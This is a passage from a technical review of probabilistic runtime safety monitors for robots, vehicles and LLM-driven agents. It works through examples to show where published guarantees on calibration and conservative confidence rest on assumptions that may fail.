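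A sudden change can cause many errors before the method compensates. Starting from δ_t = 0.1, the update rule allows 23 errors in a row before it forces an infinite margin. The monitor also adds new prediction errors to the record it uses to compute the margin, so the margin will often widen sooner, but the bound does not guarantee this.

Strict targets create the opposite problem. With δ = 0.001 and the same step size, a single error lowers δ_t from 0.001 to about −0.004. Each correct prediction then raises it by only 0.000005, so the monitor has to use an infinite margin for about 800 steps and raises a constant alarm throughout. A smaller step size shortens the alarm but makes the monitor slower to react.

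The method also needs to observe the outcome of each prediction to update its margin. Lin and colleagues predict only five steps ahead, so the true distance soon becomes available. If an alarm triggers the fallback, however, the distance that would have occurred without it is never observed. Updating with the distance observed under the fallback would adjust the margin to the wrong system.

### Two cars in unfamiliar conditions

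To reduce the false alarms that a wide margin causes, Lin and colleagues combine the adaptive method with incremental learning, which improves the predictor. The monitor saves sequences of movements that it predicted badly and sorts them into clusters. It trains a separate predictor on each cluster that differs enough from earlier data. During operation, it selects the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent movements. It keeps the old predictors because retraining a single network can worsen its predictions in familiar situations. The bound on the long-run error rate still holds when the predictor changes, whereas a monitor with fixed calibration would need new calibration data.

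The combination was tested in two simulations. In the first, a small car drives through a square of hallways and measures the distance to the walls with 21 laser beams. The unfamiliar conditions were three or five missing beams, or random errors added to the measurements. In the second, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track encounters up to five others. Both cars must keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and the monitor predicts violations up to five steps ahead.

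The baselines were the prediction without any margin, ordinary conformal prediction, robust conformal prediction, and the adaptive method without incremental learning. Each cell gives the share of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of its alarms that were right. The values are averages over ten trials under the most severe version of each condition.

| Method | Five beams missing | Noisy measurements | Up to five other vehicles |
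|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The combination predicted the most violations in all three conditions, and its alarms came almost the full five steps before the violations. With noisy measurements or more vehicles, incremental learning also recovered some of the precision lost by using the adaptive margin. Still, about four in ten alarms for the race car were false.

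With five missing beams, the adaptive method kept its error rate within the long-run bound but predicted only 56% of violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction. The bound can mean little for safety because a car is usually far from any wall, so a monitor can be right at most steps and still fail near the walls. The improvement to 94% came from the better predictor, and it lowered the precision from 0.92 to 0.76.

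The bottom row gives results for a monitor that has already learned from the new condition. The team also chose some training settings separately for each condition, partly based on how often the car crashed under it. The row for the adaptive method alone is a more realistic guide to how a monitor would perform when it first encounters missing beams.

### Adaptation without labels

Labels for incremental learning take almost no effort to obtain, because the car's later position shows whether the prediction was right. Mao and colleagues consider a case where labels are hard to obtain. Some of their monitors first predict a future camera image, and then a network called the evaluator classifies that image as safe or unsafe. Predicted images are blurry and distorted, so they differ from the real images used to train the evaluator.

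They adapt the evaluator to each image with a method called MEMO, which works in three steps:

1. Make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast.
2. Average the evaluator's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" over the copies.
3. Adjust the network slightly so that this average moves closer to 0 or 1, and then classify the image.

The idea is that small changes to an image should not affect the verdict, so a network that gives consistent and decisive answers is more likely to be right. The table shows the results on 500 strongly distorted images per system, which the team labelled by hand for the test. A missed danger is an unsafe image that the evaluator classified as safe.

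| System | F1 score before → after | Missed dangers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 63.9% → 81.7% | 52.8% → 7.1% |
| Cart pole | 67.2% → 76.5% | 21.5% → 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 93.0% → 94.1% | 18.3% → 9.2% |

On normal images, the adapted evaluator was slightly worse. Its F1 score for the racing car fell from 99.6% to 97.1%.

These results do not support Mao and colleagues' claim that the adaptation maintains calibration guarantees when conditions change. They measure whether the verdicts are right, and the paper reports no calibration error for the adapted evaluator on distorted images. The third step of the method could make calibration worse. Suppose the average probability of "safe" is 0.7, and 70% of such images are safe. Moving the probability to 0.8 makes the answer more decisive but overstates the chance of safety by 0.1.

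The conformal bounds do not solve this problem. Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen when a trajectory is unfamiliar, but the width for each confidence bin comes from the calibration data and stays fixed. An unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.98 therefore gets the same interval as a familiar image with that confidence.

Without labels from the new conditions, no method can preserve a calibration guarantee under every possible shift. Suppose a dry road and a road with invisible ice produce the same camera images, and the car stays safe in 95% of cases on the dry road but 60% on the icy one. A monitor that uses only the images must report the same confidence on both roads. To be conservative on both, it must report at most 0.60.

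A guarantee without new labels therefore needs an assumption about what has stayed the same. In the fog example, engineers might assume that trips in each kind of weather are safe as often as before. They can then measure the new share of foggy trips without knowing any outcomes. If it has risen from 10% to 50%, they count each foggy calibration trip five times and each clear one 5/9 times, which gives the correct confidence of 0.82. But this works only if the calibration data include enough foggy trips, and it fails if the new fog is thicker than the old.

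MEMO could keep a guarantee under familiar conditions if the evaluator returned to its original settings after each image. Engineers could then apply the same adaptation to every calibration image and calibrate the adapted scores. The new image would still be exchangeable with the calibration images, but only while conditions stayed the same.

When the environment changes, engineers need at least some new outcomes. They could let the evaluator adapt without labels, then choose a few runs at random and label only those. If the adapted monitor reported 0.99 confidence before each of these runs, two failures in the first seven would be enough to reject that figure.

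## What does a confidence computed from a model take for granted?

A monitor can also compute its confidence from a model of the system, instead of learning from past outcomes how often its scores are right. It can then compute a confidence for situations nobody has recorded, but any error in the model carries over into that confidence.

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* describes a monitor of this kind. Its model is a probabilistic automaton with a finite number of states. Some moves between states have known probabilities, and others are possible but have no known probability. Before the system runs, engineers calculate each state's probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. During operation, the monitor only has to look these values up.

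### How the monitor gets its number

The work before operation has three steps:

1. Divide the range of possible states into boxes of equal size. If any point in one box can move into another box under some control command, the automaton allows that move.
2. Simulate the system, record the errors of its perception and state estimation, and give each size of error the probability with which it occurred.
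3. For each box and each next command, use a model checker (a program that examines every behaviour of a finite model) to find the lowest probability of staying safe.

The model checker computes the lowest probability because the automaton doesn't specify how likely the merely possible moves are. If points in a box can reach either of two other boxes, the calculation assumes the worse one at every step.

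During operation, a state estimator turns the sensor readings into a belief b(s), the probability that the system is in state s. With G(s, u) as the stored safety value for state s and next command u, the monitor reports

$$\hat p = \sum_s b(s)\,G(s,u).$$

Suppose the underwater vehicle's estimator gives a probability of 0.70 that the vehicle is in the middle of its safe band, 0.25 that it is nearer the pipe, and 0.05 that it is at the edge. The stored safety values are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40. The confidence is

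$$0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.938.$$

A monitor that used only the most likely region would report a confidence of 0.99. Nearly half of the remaining doubt (0.03 out of 0.062) comes from the edge, where the vehicle is unlikely to be.

### Three premises and how they fail

The paper proves that this confidence is conservative under three premises:

- the abstraction is conservative, meaning that from every state the real system is at least as likely to stay safe as the table states;
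- the state estimator is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a state probability p, the system is in that state in a fraction p of cases;
- once the true state is known, the monitor's number carries no further information about safety.

The table shows what the true probability could be when the monitor reports 0.938 and one premise fails.

| What is wrong | True probability of safety |
|---|---|
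| Safety in the middle of the band is 0.90, not 0.99 | 0.875 |
| Safety at the edge is 0.10, not 0.40 | 0.923 |
| The vehicle is in the three regions with frequencies 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.845 |
| A vehicle wrongly thought to be away from the edge never turns back in time | 0.918 |

A small error in the most likely region affects the confidence more than a large error at the edge. But errors can also reinforce each other. The wrong value for the edge changes the confidence by only 0.015 if the estimator is right, but by 0.06 if the vehicle is actually at the edge 20% of the time.

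The boxes make the abstraction conservative about movement, provided that the equations of motion are right. But the error frequencies for perception describe average behaviour in simulation, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can prove this part conservative. Engineers often don't know whether raising or lowering these probabilities would be more cautious.

Error frequencies also don't show whether errors come in runs. Suppose a vehicle in the middle of the band gets into danger only after two bad readings in a row, and 10% of readings are bad. If the errors are independent, the risk is 1% and the table contains 0.99. If a patch of murky water always spoils both readings, the risk is 10% and the right value is 0.90, as in the first row above.

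The second premise can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a filter that assumes too little sensor noise. An attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs breaks the premise of random error altogether, because the attacker can choose the errors that raise the confidence most.

An estimator that meets the paper's definition of calibration may still not be good enough for the proof. The definition applies to one state at a time, but the proof requires all the beliefs to be right together among cases in which the monitor reports the same number. In the following invented example, the three kinds of case are equally common.

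| Beliefs (middle, nearer, edge) | True region | Reported confidence | True probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Middle | 0.945 | 0.99 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Edge | 0.695 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Nearer | 0.650 | 0.90 |

When this estimator gives a region a probability of 0.5, the vehicle is in that region exactly half the time, so each individual belief is calibrated. But when the monitor reports a confidence of 0.695, the vehicle stays safe only 40% of the time. The theorem therefore needs a stronger premise than it states, and engineers should check the calibration of the final confidence as well as that of the estimator.

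The third premise is doubtful because the controller usually acts on the same estimate as the monitor. If the estimator wrongly places the vehicle in the middle of the band, the monitor reports a high confidence and the controller does not turn the vehicle away from the edge. The table accounts for the next command, but later commands depend on later estimates, which may repeat the mistake if a filter carries its belief forward. Among vehicles that are actually at the edge, those with a high reported confidence are then in more danger than the others.

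### The water-tank test

The team tested the monitor on two simulated tanks, each holding 100 units of water and losing 4.3 per step. A controller can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. The sensors are noisy and sometimes read "empty" or "full" regardless of the level. A state counts as safe if neither tank runs dry or overflows in the next 10 steps. The automaton had 51,005 starting states, and checking them all took about 24 hours on a server with 80 processors.

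Of 500 trials of 50 steps each, 74 ended in a failure. The monitor that averaged over the estimated distribution of water levels overstated safety by only 0.0009 on average, counting just the bins where its confidence was too high. A simpler version that looked up the mean estimated level overstated safety by 0.0082 on the same measure, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.828, compared with 0.867 for the averaging monitor.

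To check the first premise, the team gave a third monitor the true water levels, so that any overconfidence could come only from the table or from chance. Its average overstatement was 0.0046, which they consider strong evidence that the abstraction is conservative. But the figure isn't zero, and an average over a bin can hide states whose values are too high. To check the second premise, they measured the ECE of the estimator's beliefs, which was 0.0066.

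These are good results under favourable conditions. The sensor noise had a known variance, the filter suited the system, and the error frequencies came from 100 runs of the simulated system itself. The test did not include conditions that the engineers had not modelled, such as a patch of murky water.

One result also casts doubt on the third premise. The monitor that averaged over beliefs separated safe from unsafe cases almost as well as the one with the true levels. The team suspects that the beliefs contain information about how well the estimator will perform in the near future. If so, the monitor's number contains information about safety beyond what the true state provides, which the theorem assumes it does not.

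### Verified for the model, claimed for the vehicle

The confidence composition method (CoCo) has a similar gap between model and reality. Its lower bound on safety is valid only if the probability of safety is 1 whenever the assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues rely on verification to establish this, but they verify a model of the vehicle rather than the vehicle itself.

Suppose real vehicles stay safe in 98% of the cases where all the assumptions hold. A confidence of 0.95 in the assumptions then supports a lower bound of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 on the probability of safety. More generally, suppose the monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, and at most a fraction u of cases with the same confidence are unsafe even though the assumptions hold. The monitor then overstates the probability of safety by at most e + u. The published theorem, which says that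 a monitor that is conservative about the assumptions is also conservative about safety, is the case u = 0.

One can defend setting the probability to 1 by reading the paper's formal definitions strictly. In them, an assumption restricts the starting state, the dynamics and the measurement model all at once, so it holds in a real run only if the verified model could have produced that run. Every run the model can produce under the assumptions is safe, so u is zero by definition.

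This keeps the theorem valid but makes the monitors' task much harder, because they would have to determine whether the model holds throughout the run. The vehicle's dynamics monitor checks whether the last four observations fit a linear approximation of its motion, within an error bound. A vehicle can pass that check and then make a turn that the linear equations describe badly.

Engineers can reduce the problem by verifying a broader model, one that allows for stronger currents or slower turns, but broader models are harder to verify. Ruchkin and colleagues started with simple models they could verify and extended them step by step. For the vehicle, they also included a parameter for delays in the heading estimate during turns.

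The researchers' experiments contained some mismatch between model and system. In the hill-climbing task, they added small random disturbances to the car's motion, and the "real" underwater vehicle was a detailed simulator whose exact equations they did not know. Their evaluation gives the share of runs that stayed safe even though the assumptions were broken. To estimate u, engineers instead need the share of runs that failed while the assumptions held.

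### A Markov chain learned from 30 runs

Engineers cannot write equations of motion for an agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a model of the agent's behavior from recorded runs. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, and the recorded runs show how often the agent moves from one state to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

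In their kitchen example, the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The chain's conditions record whether the ten minutes are over, but not how much time has passed, so the monitor reports the same confidence one minute after the agent has left as it does after nine. That confidence is an average over these moments, and more recorded runs would only make the average more precise. Adding a condition such as "away for more than five minutes" would help, but each added condition can double the number of states.

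Moves that never occurred in the records are a second difficulty. For household agents, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary occurrence of every move that the experts consider possible. Suppose four moves are possible from some state, and the agent was in that state 10 times without making the dangerous one. The chain gives that move a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. After 1,000 such visits, it would be about 0.1%. With little data, the confidence depends heavily on the imaginary occurrences. In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues use plain frequencies, so a dangerous move that never occurred gets a probability of zero.

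With enough runs, the method gives a statistical guarantee that the computed probability of safety is within a chosen margin of the true one, except for a small chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative. For a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the household chains need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving chains need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being checked. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the monitors they tested. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether the warnings are useful with little data.

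Even with enough runs, a margin of 0.1 means that a reported 0.938 could really be 0.838. The guarantee also covers only errors in estimating the chain. If the conditions leave out something important, as in the kitchen example, no number of runs makes the guarantee valid for the real agent.

In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small, old language model, controlled a simulated agent. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. When the monitor stopped every run whose confidence fell below 0.9, only 2.6% became unsafe, but 10.4% completed the task. If every run that the monitor didn't stop either became unsafe or completed the task, about a fifth of those runs became unsafe even though their confidence never fell below 0.9. This fraction isn't a proper test of calibration, because the monitor had already removed most runs. When the monitor added a warning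 to the agent's instructions instead of stopping the run, 14.1% of runs became unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system without a language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in six safe scenarios, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and 0.01 seconds is too little time for any fallback. The false alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Wang and colleagues describe the probabilities as well calibrated, but they report no calibration error, and warning times don't measure calibration.

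### Learning from a simulator

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the monitor cannot see the true state. In its example, an aircraft approaches a runway while ground vehicles cross it, and the aircraft has only noisy observations of where the vehicles are. Engineers supply the possible states and moves, and the learner estimates a range for each probability from simulator runs in which the true states are visible. The monitor then reports the highest risk that these ranges allow.

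The risk computed from the learned ranges is guaranteed never to be lower than the risk computed by an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities, as long as the model has the right states and the ranges contain the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true values as the number of runs grows without limit. Their proof doesn't give the probability that the ranges contain the true values after a particular number of runs, which engineers would need before using the monitor.

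In two of the tests, learning continued until the simulator had passed through more than a million states. The team then compared the monitors with the ideal one on new observation sequences, 500 for most benchmarks. In the benchmark with two robots that must not collide, the learned monitor almost never understated the risk, while a model with single values understated it in nearly half of the sequences, mostly by a little.

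The team tested the condition about the right states by hiding some variables from the learner. In the aircraft benchmark, the monitor became less accurate but still missed fewer dangers than the ideal monitor, though it raised more false alarms. In a model of the board game snakes and ladders, it understated the risk for some sequences and, at some thresholds, missed more dangers than the ideal monitor. A wrong set of states can therefore cancel the monitor's built-in caution, and engineers may not know in advance whether it will.

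Every method had trouble with large models. On the larger aircraft benchmark, with 10,760 states, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one, possibly because violations were rare in the runs. The experiment on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours.

All of these comparisons used known models, because the ideal monitor can't be computed without one. In practice, the learner's estimates would converge to the risk in the simulator. If simulated ground vehicles always stop at the runway and real ones sometimes don't, more simulated runs will increase the monitor's confidence in a risk estimate that is too low.

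### What published guarantees assume

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on machines controlled by software. They labelled each assumption by what it concerns, sometimes with more than one label, and 53.8% of the labels concern the model itself.

The right-hand column shows whether a running system can check each assumption. These answers are inferred from the monitors described so far, since Li and colleagues did not sort the assumptions this way.

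| What the assumption concerns | Share of labels | What a running system can check |
|---|---|---|
| How the model represents the system | 35.5% | Little directly, though failed predictions can reveal a problem |
| Whether the model fits the real system | 14.3% | Whether recent movements match the predictions |
| Fixed tools, such as simulators and cost maps | 10.0% | Very little, since engineers have to compare them with field data |
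| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Little without a second sensor or a later, better measurement |
| The surroundings and other agents | 7.1% | What they have done so far |
| The starting or operating region | 6.0% | How probable it is that the estimated state lies inside it |

The last row is the easiest to monitor. The underwater vehicle's monitor does this with weighted simulated positions, and Ruchkin and colleagues used a similar method for the hill-climbing car's starting position and sensor errors. This check is often useful because the survey found that many safety guarantees hold only from a stated starting region. The first row is the broadest and includes choices such as which conditions define a state in a Markov chain. If such a choice is wrong, a monitor built on the same chain has no variable that could reveal the mistake.

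Safety guarantees included assumptions about perception less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance did, although missed obstacles are an obvious cause of accidents. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare in all of them. Most papers treated a network as just another function in the model and did not state how smooth or well calibrated it has to be.

These shares describe the assumptions researchers wrote down, which may differ from those their guarantees need. Page limits may have led researchers to leave some assumptions out. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by hand, and they warn that they may have put some about sensing or neural networks under the broad label for model representation.

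Some sensing assumptions are easy to check once stated precisely. One guarantee in the survey holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, and a monitor can verify that by counting the missing ones.

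## How can doubt about the assumption models be expressed and reduced?

A monitor computes its confidence from an assumption model, which is a mathematical model of dynamics, sensors or surroundings. Suppose the underwater vehicle's monitor reports a confidence of 0.999, but its engineers think there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong. That 5% is second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about a stated probability. The monitor's report includes only the 0.1% risk and omits the 5%, which is fifty times as large.

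### A worst case from two numbers

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, calculate how much such a doubt can matter. An assessor believes with probability 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y, and is willing to say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this belief is that the failure probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and that the system always fails if the assessor is wrong. The overall failure probability is then

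$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

For x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, the worst case is 0.051. The monitor's 0.999 therefore supports a confidence of only 0.949 (0.95 × 0.999). Even if the model implied one failure in a million runs, the worst case would still be just over 0.05.

Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason differently during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its main protection software was meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system was more reliable. In some of the discussion, people seemed to assume that reasonable confidence in the stricter figure made the weaker one certain. By the formula, supporting the weaker figure requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter one. With 99% confidence,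 the worst case is about one failure in 100 demands.

The formula is conservative because it assumes that a wrong model always leads to failure. If engineers can show that the failure probability is at most w even when the model is wrong, the bound becomes (1 − x)y + xw. In Ruchkin and colleagues' simulated missions, 94% of the runs with broken assumptions failed, so w = 0.94 and the bound falls only to 0.048. In open water with few obstacles, w might be 0.1, which would give 0.006.

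The value of x is harder to justify than the arithmetic. It describes belief in one particular model, so it cannot be estimated as a frequency from logs of that model's past use. The closest substitute is how often models that engineers trusted this much later turned out to be wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often prove wrong, and that even the best ones cannot justify complete confidence.

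### Does the doubt collapse into one number?

One objection to treating second-order uncertainty separately is that the extra layer of probability seems pointless, because it can be averaged into a single number. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a vehicle never fails, and otherwise expect it to stay safe in 90% of runs. The probability that it survives the next run is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, the same as for a vehicle whose survival probability is known to be 0.99.

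For a single run, the objection is correct, and the fallback decision should be the same for both vehicles. Other questions have different answers.

| Question | Known 0.99 | 90/10 mix of 1.0 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next run is safe | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of 100 runs without failure | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the next run after one failure | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the next run after 20 safe runs | 0.99 | 0.9987 |
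| Probability that two such components fail in the same run | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Both vehicles average one failure in 100 runs, but the vehicle from the mix will have either none or about ten, so it is more likely to complete all 100 without failing. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves the general result that if the average failure probability is q, the probability of surviving t runs is at least (1 − q)ᵗ and at most 1 − q. The lower limit applies when the failure probability is known to be exactly q.

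Using the average is therefore safe for predicting survival, but the prediction can be much too pessimistic. If engineers use the worst case of 0.051 from the first example, they get a 0.5% chance of 100 runs without failure. The belief behind that number guarantees a chance of at least 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 86%.

Ranking two systems by their average probability of failure can also put them in the wrong order for surviving many demands. Strigini and Wright compare a system known to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand with one whose average is a hundred times higher but which is almost certainly either perfect or useless. The first has a 0.905 probability of surviving 1,000 demands, and the second has a probability of almost 0.99.

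The second-order uncertainty therefore matters to someone deciding how long to deploy a vehicle before the next review or whether to pay for more tests. Tests soon show which kind of vehicle the one in the mix is, but they teach the engineers nothing new about the other. For a fleet of 100 vehicles that all depend on the same doubtful model, the mix means a 10% chance of losing about ten at once, which may be far worse than losing one now and then.

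The last row of the table shows a case in which averaging is dangerous. Suppose two redundant components share the same doubtful model but otherwise fail independently. Multiplying their average failure probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But the model has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, and if it is wrong, each component has a failure probability of 0.1, so the true probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Strigini and Wright also warn that their safe limit does not always apply to systems with several components.

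### Four ways to represent the doubt

Engineers can represent doubt about a model in several ways, which need different inputs and fail in different circumstances.

| Representation | What engineers supply | What narrows it | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges of probabilities | A lowest and highest value for each probability in the model | More recorded cases | When many low values combine, or a long mission repeats them |
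| Distribution over models | A list of models and a weight for each | Outcomes that some models predict better than others | When the weights are arbitrary, or no listed model is right (the result can then be too narrow) |
| Set of distributions | A rule for which distributions are possible | Outcomes that rule out some of them | When the rule allows both very high and very low confidence |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A few beliefs, such as 95% confidence in a limit | Failure-free runs | When there are no relevant runs and the doubt exceeds the acceptable risk |

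Ranges are the easiest to add to an existing monitor. In the automaton example, the safety values 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40 gave a confidence of 0.938. If engineers can defend only the lower values 0.97, 0.85 and 0.20, the confidence is

$$0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.90.$$

The vehicle's estimated position may also be uncertain. If the probabilities of the three regions could be 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, the confidence falls to 0.84. Probability ranges also widen over time. If the probability of surviving one step is between 0.97 and 0.99, the probability of surviving ten steps is between 0.74 and 0.90.

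A range can account for having few recorded cases, but not for a variable the model leaves out, such as how long the household agent has been away from the stove.

A set of distributions can be less cautious than separate ranges, because it can exclude combinations that never occur. Suppose a current can lower safety in the middle of the band or near its edges, but not both at once. One model has the safety values 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40, and the other has 0.99, 0.85 and 0.20. They give confidences of 0.924 and 0.916, and the lower of these is still above the 0.90 that separate ranges give. The engineers have to justify the claim that the two effects never coincide.

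To use a distribution over models, engineers must weight each model, even if they have no basis for choosing the weights. A model of the taxiing aircraft by Asaadi and colleagues shows how much an arbitrary choice can matter. It divides the aircraft's position across the runway into nine intervals and gives all nine equal probability when the observations are unlike the data used to build the model. Seven of these intervals lie within 2 metres of the centreline. A monitor with no information about position would therefore report a confidence of 7/9, or 0.78, that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. If the model instead gave every metre of a 30-metre runway equal probability, the confidence would be 4/30, or 0.13.

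Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single distribution cannot express ignorance of the underlying probabilities. The probability of drawing the ace of spades from a complete pack of cards is 1/52, but an unknown pack may contain several aces of spades or none. Manchingal and colleagues object that Bayesian averaging turns this ignorance into one estimate. They prefer intervals or sets of distributions, which can start wide and then narrow as evidence arrives.

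Manchingal and colleagues also report that networks with such outputs were better calibrated on CIFAR-10 than Bayesian networks and ensembles. This is limited support for using them in safety monitors, because they advocate the approach and the test was to recognise objects in small photographs. To compare a set with ordinary predictions, they reduce it to the probability at its centre, whereas a conservative monitor would use the lowest probability in the set.

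### How failure-free runs reduce the doubt

Conservative Bayesian inference starts with a few stated beliefs and considers every prior distribution that agrees with them. It then uses the prior that gives the worst result after the evidence. Bishop and colleagues work this out for an assessor who has confidence 1 − x in a limit y and then observes n runs without failure. The worst prior gives probability 1 − x to the value y and probability x to some higher value z. The assessor's failure probability is then at most

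$$\max_{z}\; \frac{(1-x)\,y(1-y)^n + x\,z(1-z)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x(1-z)^n}.$$

With no runs, the worst z is 1, which gives x + y − xy again. A single safe run rules out a system that always fails, so z has to be lower. For 5% doubt about a limit of 0.001, the bound falls quickly:

| Failure-free runs | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00102 |

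The bound can never fall below y, because the worst-case prior puts all of the trusted belief at y. The assessor can get a lower bound only by giving some probability to the system having no faults. In one published example, 95% confidence in a limit y of 0.0005 gives a bound of 0.00052 after 1,000 failure-free demands. If the assessor also gave a 50% chance to there being no faults, the bound would be 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues, who calculated the example, think an expert could defend such a belief for a very simple, formally verified program. It would be hard to defend for a perception network that already makes errors on some test images.

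The runs count as evidence only if they represent actual use and somebody notices every failure. A thousand safe runs in clear water do not reduce doubt about murky water, where the worst case remains 0.051.

Researchers have applied the same method to other doubts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the assessor's doubt about whether the test runs were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, ask how probable it is that two redundant channels fail together no more often than independent channels would.

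Doubt about whether two channels fail independently can matter as much as the common cause did for the two protective barriers. If each channel fails once in 100 demands and the assessor gives a 10% chance to the worst case, in which the channels always fail together, the joint failure probability is at most about 0.0011 (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01).

### Testing a whole set of models

Engineers can also check during operation whether any model in the set still fits. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out that a single model learned from finite data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so engineers learn little from an alarm that it is wrong. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the evidence contradicts every model in the set.

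The set specifies which probabilities are possible for the next state, given everything that has happened so far. The real system is consistent with the set if its true probabilities always lie within these limits. The true probabilities may change from step to step, and the system does not have to be a Markov chain.

Their example is a robot on a line of cells. In the model, a move succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the robot one cell in the opposite direction. To allow for error, the set includes every success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. Both probabilities are outside the range.

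As in the earlier betting tests, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm at 20. A bet is allowed only if the stake cannot grow on average under any distribution in the set. For a move to the right, the monitor could multiply the stake by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. The least favourable case in the set for this bet is a success probability of 0.85, which gives an average factor of

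$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995.$$

If the real probability is 0.95 and the robot always tries to move right, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 67 steps. If the real system is consistent with the set, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for any other monitor with the same guarantee, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early on every run that the set allows. The proof covers sets defined by ranges and, more generally, sets with finitely many corners.

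In practice, how soon the monitor raises the alarm depends on what information it uses to choose its bets. The team compared several kinds of information using a robot on a line of 13 cells that tries to move left 90% of the time.

| Information used for the bets | Average steps to alarm, best fixed setting | Average steps to alarm, setting learned during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell and move separately | – | 2,100 |
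| Only the predicted probability of each outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| Predicted probability and position | 175 | 350 |
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 | – |

The first monitor is slow because it estimates the same wind separately in every cell. The second can miss the wind completely. If the robot tries to move left and right equally often, and its left moves succeed 95% of the time and its right moves 55%, the average is the 75% that the model predicts.

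The team's own monitor divides the stake equally among 300 betting rules and adds up their results. The total is always at least as large as the most successful rule's result, so a rule that keeps winning eventually triggers the alarm. In theory, with a continuous range of rules instead of 300, the total evidence trails that of the best fixed rule by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

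Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of environment, model error and range width, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. The 23 simulated environments included 18 standard Markov chains and five grids with a wind that the model left out. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148 combinations where the model or the set was correct.

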